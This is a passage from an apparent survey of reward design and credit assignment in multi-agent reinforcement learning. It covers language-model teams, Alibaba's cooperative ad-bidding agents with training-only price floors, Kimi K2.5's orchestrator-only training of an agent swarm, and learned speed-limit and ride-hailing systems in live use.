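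For example, if $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are all 1 and $s$ is a quarter, success is worth 2 to a worker and 1.25 to the planner. The planner puts 60% more weight on valid tool calls, relative to accuracy, than a worker does, although the stated weights are the same for both. This supports Zhang's argument in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that credit assignment is part of reward design. Only four of the survey's 56 main methods are for teams.

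Deshmukh and colleagues come closer to testing a trade-off. Their four agents answer science questions in turn, and the team's reward combines individual correctness with agreement on the correct answer. The researchers trained teams with three different weightings of these two terms.

| Weight on individual correctness | Final reward, MAGRPO | Final reward, COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
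| 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC did better than MAGRPO when agreement counted toward the reward, but worse when only individual correctness counted. With ten questions and standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.04, the reversal could be due to chance. The scores are also for the blended reward, so they do not show whether a team gave up some correctness for agreement. The two goals hardly conflict, since a team whose members all answer correctly does well on both.

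COSAC's credit estimates could shift the balance between individual correctness and agreement. Suppose agreement requires four correct answers and each agent is right half the time, independently. A correct answer from the last agent completes the agreement if the other three are right, and otherwise has no effect. A model that adds up separate contributions gives that answer a credit of one eighth in both cases. The same model can represent individual correctness exactly, so the agents would receive accurate credit for correctness but only averaged credit for agreement. Adding terms for pairs of agents can help. In a two-agent game where only the combination of actions mattered, these terms raised the share of reward variation the model explained from 18% to 64%.

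None of these experiments includes a separate term for token cost, delay or safety in the team's reward. *MALBO* (2025) treats accuracy and cost as separate objectives, but it chooses which model fills each role and doesn't divide reward among the models. *CAPO* (2025), which studies a single model, reports that penalizing reasoning errors too heavily made answers longer and less accurate.

Zhang's survey of team training found that researchers set the weights by hand in every mixed reward it covers. It found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop, although stopping earlier can save tokens and time. Its clearest example of a reward for speed comes from Kimi's agent swarm, whose developer reduced that reward to zero during training.

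A hypothetical example illustrates what remains untested. A planner can write a long or a short plan, and the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens the team writes.

| Plan | Tokens in plan | Tokens in answer | Accuracy | Team's reward | Planner's reward if it pays only for its own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 600 | 300 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Short | 100 | 900 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.78 |

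If the planner is penalised only for its own tokens, it writes the short plan, and the team becomes less accurate and uses more tokens overall. If the final score included a penalty for all the tokens, C3 would favour the long plan, because each continuation includes the answer that follows. Even then, the penalty might have little effect on the agents, as with the single model that Liu and colleagues trained. A direct test would train the same team with several sizes of token penalty, using a shared score and using C3, and record accuracy and token use separately.

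Token costs would also make removing an agent more useful. C3 shows which of the planner's messages is best, but it doesn't show whether the planner is worth its token cost unless one of the alternatives is a blank message. Removing the planner measures this directly.

Both methods can fail to penalize a safety fault that agents share, because the penalty cancels out, as the fixed emissions penalty did with three plants. If two agents each pass on the same private detail, neither loses credit for the leak, however heavily the designer weights safety.

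## Systems in live use

In a live service, agents deal with real customers, money and traffic, at a scale few simulators match. But the results are often harder to interpret, because engineers tend to change the reward together with the algorithm, the data and the safety rules, and companies choose which results to publish. Few public tests compare two ways of dividing reward in a working service, and the clearest comes from Alibaba's advertising platform.

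### Automated bidding at Alibaba

Advertisers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, compete in auctions to show their advertisements. Many set a budget and a goal, which can be clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts, and let the platform's agent choose their bids. In the simplest auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, first compared two rewards in simulated auctions between two bidders. With a local reward, each agent receives the value of the slots it wins, and the agent with the larger budget outbids its rival even for slots the rival values more. With a global reward, each agent receives the total value won by both. When budgets were ample, the global reward raised total value from about 57 to 64, but the platform's revenue fell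 from 69–85 to 26–30.

The platform's revenue falls because the advertisers' total value depends on who wins each slot, not on the price. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to another. If both bid those amounts, the first wins and pays the second's bid of 6. If the second bids 1, the first still wins but pays 1, which leaves more of its budget for later auctions. Agents rewarded with the total value therefore learn to bid low. Their reward is global across the advertisers but gives no weight to the platform's revenue.

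To get something between the two extremes, Wen and colleagues give agent $i$ a share of the total value $r_{\text{tot}}$ that grows with its bid $b_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{e^{b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\tau}}\; r_{\text{tot}}.$$

The parameter $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how evenly the agents share. For bids of 3 and 2, the shares are:

| τ | Share for the bid of 3 | Share for the bid of 2 |
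|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% |

When $\tau$ is near 0, the winner takes everything and the agents compete. When $\tau$ is very large, they share equally and cooperate.

Wen and colleagues also derive when the bidder who values a slot less will let the other win. Their published theorem has the fraction in the threshold upside down, but their proof leads to the correct condition. If the slot is worth $v_1$ to one bidder and a smaller amount $v_2$ to the other, the second gives way when

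$$\frac{v_2}{v_1} \le \frac{1 + e^{-(b_{\max} - b_{\min})/\tau}}{2},$$

where $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest bids allowed. In their main experiments, bids run from 0 to 5 and $\tau$ is 4, so the second bidder gives way if the slot is worth less than about 64% as much to it as to the first.

A difference reward would divide credit by each agent's contribution to total value, rather than by its bid as this formula does. In the example above, the first bidder's win adds 10 − 6 = 4 to total value, and a win by the second would add 6 − 10 = −4. Leaving budgets aside, each agent would then gain only by winning slots it values more than the other agents do. Wen and colleagues did not test this reward, and it would not protect revenue either, since the total still excludes the price.

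### Price floors that exist only in training

To protect revenue, Wen and colleagues pair each bidding agent with a second agent that sets a minimum bid, called a bar. A bidder that stays below its bar receives no reward for that auction. If the bidder clears the bar, the bar-setting agent receives the price paid in the auction as its reward, so it tries to set the bar as high as the bidder will still clear. The platform removes the bars after training, which leaves the auction rules unchanged, and the bidders keep bidding higher.

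Offline tests on logged auctions from November 2020 show the effect of $\tau$ without bars, when the three groups of advertisers have unequal budgets:

| τ | Advertisers' total value | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (competing) | 99.6 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 101.2 | 74.8 |
| Unlimited (cooperating) | 101.9 | 57.5 |

Partial sharing raised total value by 1.6% and lowered revenue by 5.7%. Full sharing added only another 0.7% to total value but cut revenue by a further 23%.

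A separate test with larger budgets kept some sharing and varied the bars:

| Bar during training | Advertisers' total value | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 | 99.6 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 | 114.3 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 | 164.9 |
| Learned | 103.9 | 134.6 |

The learned bars raised revenue by 35% with almost no change in total value. A fixed bar of 4, close to the highest bid allowed, raised revenue much more but reduced total value. The height of the bar is therefore a second way to control the trade-off between advertisers and the platform.

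### The live test

Wen and colleagues then ran the partly cooperative agents, trained with learned bars, on 1% of Taobao's display advertising traffic from 30 January to 3 February 2021. They compared these agents with competing agents and scaled the results so that the competing agents' total value and revenue were both 100.

| Measure | Competing | Partly sharing, with bars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
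| Value to advertisers seeking clicks | 31.4 | 32.9 | +4.8% |
| Value to advertisers seeking purchases | 48.2 | 50.3 | +4.4% |
| Value to advertisers seeking cart additions | 20.4 | 21.4 | +4.9% |
| Total value | 100.0 | 104.6 | +4.6% |
| Platform's revenue | 100.0 | 96.1 | −3.9% |

All three groups gained, and advertisers received about 9% more value per unit of money spent. Some individual advertisers may still have lost, because the agents learn one policy for each group.

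Neither system is better on both objectives, so the choice depends on how the designer weights them. If the designer measures both as percentage changes, the partly cooperative system is better only if revenue gets less than about 54% of the weight. Wen and colleagues do not give a weighting. They conclude that their method guarantees the platform's revenue, but revenue fell in live use.

The experiment did not test sharing without bars, or full sharing, in live use, so it shows the effect of the whole package rather than of reward sharing alone. It lasted only five days, and the published results have no error bars.

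### A weight on revenue

Alibaba's search advertising team gave revenue an explicit weight. In *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2021) score a set of bidding policies by its change in total sales minus the size of its change in revenue, both relative to an older bidding method. A set that raised sales by 4.6% and lowered revenue by 3.9% would score only 0.7 points. Higher revenue also lowers the score, because the researchers expect advertisers to dislike paying more for their extra sales. They then add 1.2 times the score of the worst-performing advertiser goal, so that training cannot neglect one goal to improve another.

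In their system, each bid is a blend of one that serves the advertiser's own goal and one that serves total sales. Offline, they removed each part in turn. The table gives results for one test day, with the older method at 100:

| Bids serve | Total sales and revenue | Click goal | Sales goal | Cart goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal only | 105.3 | 104.9 | 106.4 | 107.8 |
| Total sales only | 112.4 | 101.3 | 109.9 | 103.2 |
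| Both | 111.6 | 106.2 | 107.2 | 112.9 |

Bids that served only the advertiser's own goal did worse than the blend on every measure. Bids that served only total sales did better than the blend on sales but worse on clicks and cart additions. The pattern was the same on a second test day.

The live test compared only the full method with the older one. Guan and colleagues gave each method 20% of traffic for 15 days in September 2020, and the full method improved the combined score for sales and revenue by an average of 4.42%. Live scores were about 5% lower than offline ones, partly because the offline simulator relied on predicted purchases. The offline differences between the three versions may therefore not fully hold in live auctions.

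### The agent swarm in Kimi K2.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided dividing credit when it trained a team of language-model agents. In its agent swarm, an orchestrator splits a task into parts, creates subagents to work on them in parallel and combines their results. Kimi's announcement describes a research preview with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. A later version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Zhang's survey of team training.

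The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations, like web search results. Moonshot says this avoids unstable training and unclear credit. The final answer alone does not show which subagents did good work, whether it is right or wrong. Research methods that credit individual messages address this problem with many extra runs, which would take a lot of computation with 100 subagents.

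When only the orchestrator learns, the global reward is also its own reward, and no other agent changes its policy during training. But the subagents cannot learn to work better with the orchestrator, so it has to work around their weaknesses.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{result}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do all the work itself. On its own, this bonus would encourage the orchestrator to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, as Mao and colleagues did with local rewards in packet routing, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded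 only for the final result.

Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to divide 30 steps of searching evenly among three subagents working in parallel, the total is 11 critical steps.

| Steps for each subagent | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 31 | 11 |
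| 5, 5, 20 | 31 | 21 |
| 10, 10, 10, plus a fourth subagent that repeats 10 | 41 | 11 |

The limit favours an even split, which finishes sooner. But the fourth subagent adds nothing to the critical steps, so the limit gives the orchestrator no direct incentive to save computation. A customer who cares about both speed and cost would need a separate term for cost.

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of search and research tasks:

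| Test | Single agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the speedup was larger at higher scores. Moonshot designed its own test around tasks that agents can split up, so a large gain on that test is unsurprising.

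Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from better use of memory. A single agent can fill its context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, while each subagent has its own context. With a method for managing its context, the single agent scored 74.9, 3.5 points below the swarm.

These tests compare a trained team with a single agent. They do not compare frozen subagents with subagents that learn from a shared or divided reward, so they cannot show whether Moonshot lost performance by avoiding credit assignment. According to Zhang, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but their public documents do not reveal whether the companies train the agents to coordinate.

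### Speed limits on a motorway

Since 8 March 2024, 67 learned controllers have set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed the system and trained the controllers in a simulator. Each controller's reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The first penalises high limits in congested traffic, the second encourages neighbouring signs to lower their limits gradually before a queue, and the third encourages high limits when the road is clear.

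The controllers warned drivers correctly about slow traffic 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for an older set of rules, and false warnings were about equally rare. The test changed the whole control method, so the improvement does not show that this reward is better than another.

The crash figures are even harder to interpret. In the year after the variable limits began, crashes at times when the signs were lowering the limit fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, while crashes at other times rose from 23.6 to 26.5. But that year began in June 2023 under the older rules, and the learned controllers ran for less than a third of it. Zhang and colleagues pooled the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

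Safety rules also change some of the agents' choices before the signs show them. At signs with the normal maximum limit, about 98% of the agents' decisions went through unchanged, but this fell to 86.5% in the eastbound rush hour. Heavy traffic is also when safety and speed are most likely to conflict, so the trade-off between them then depends on the rules as well as the reward. The published road data cover warnings, response times and crashes, but not the travel times a designer would need to check that trade-off.

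### Ride-hailing

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has also deployed reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that a learned system for matching drivers with passengers raised total driver income by more than 1.3% in live tests in several cities. These tests, too, compared matching methods, not rewards.

In a simulation with real orders, *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that agents rewarded with the drivers' average income did slightly worse on the total value of orders than agents rewarded with their own driver's income. The researchers suggest that the effects of other drivers hid each agent's contribution. The individual reward also included a bonus for trips that ended where demand was high, which encouraged the agents to spread out without sharing income.
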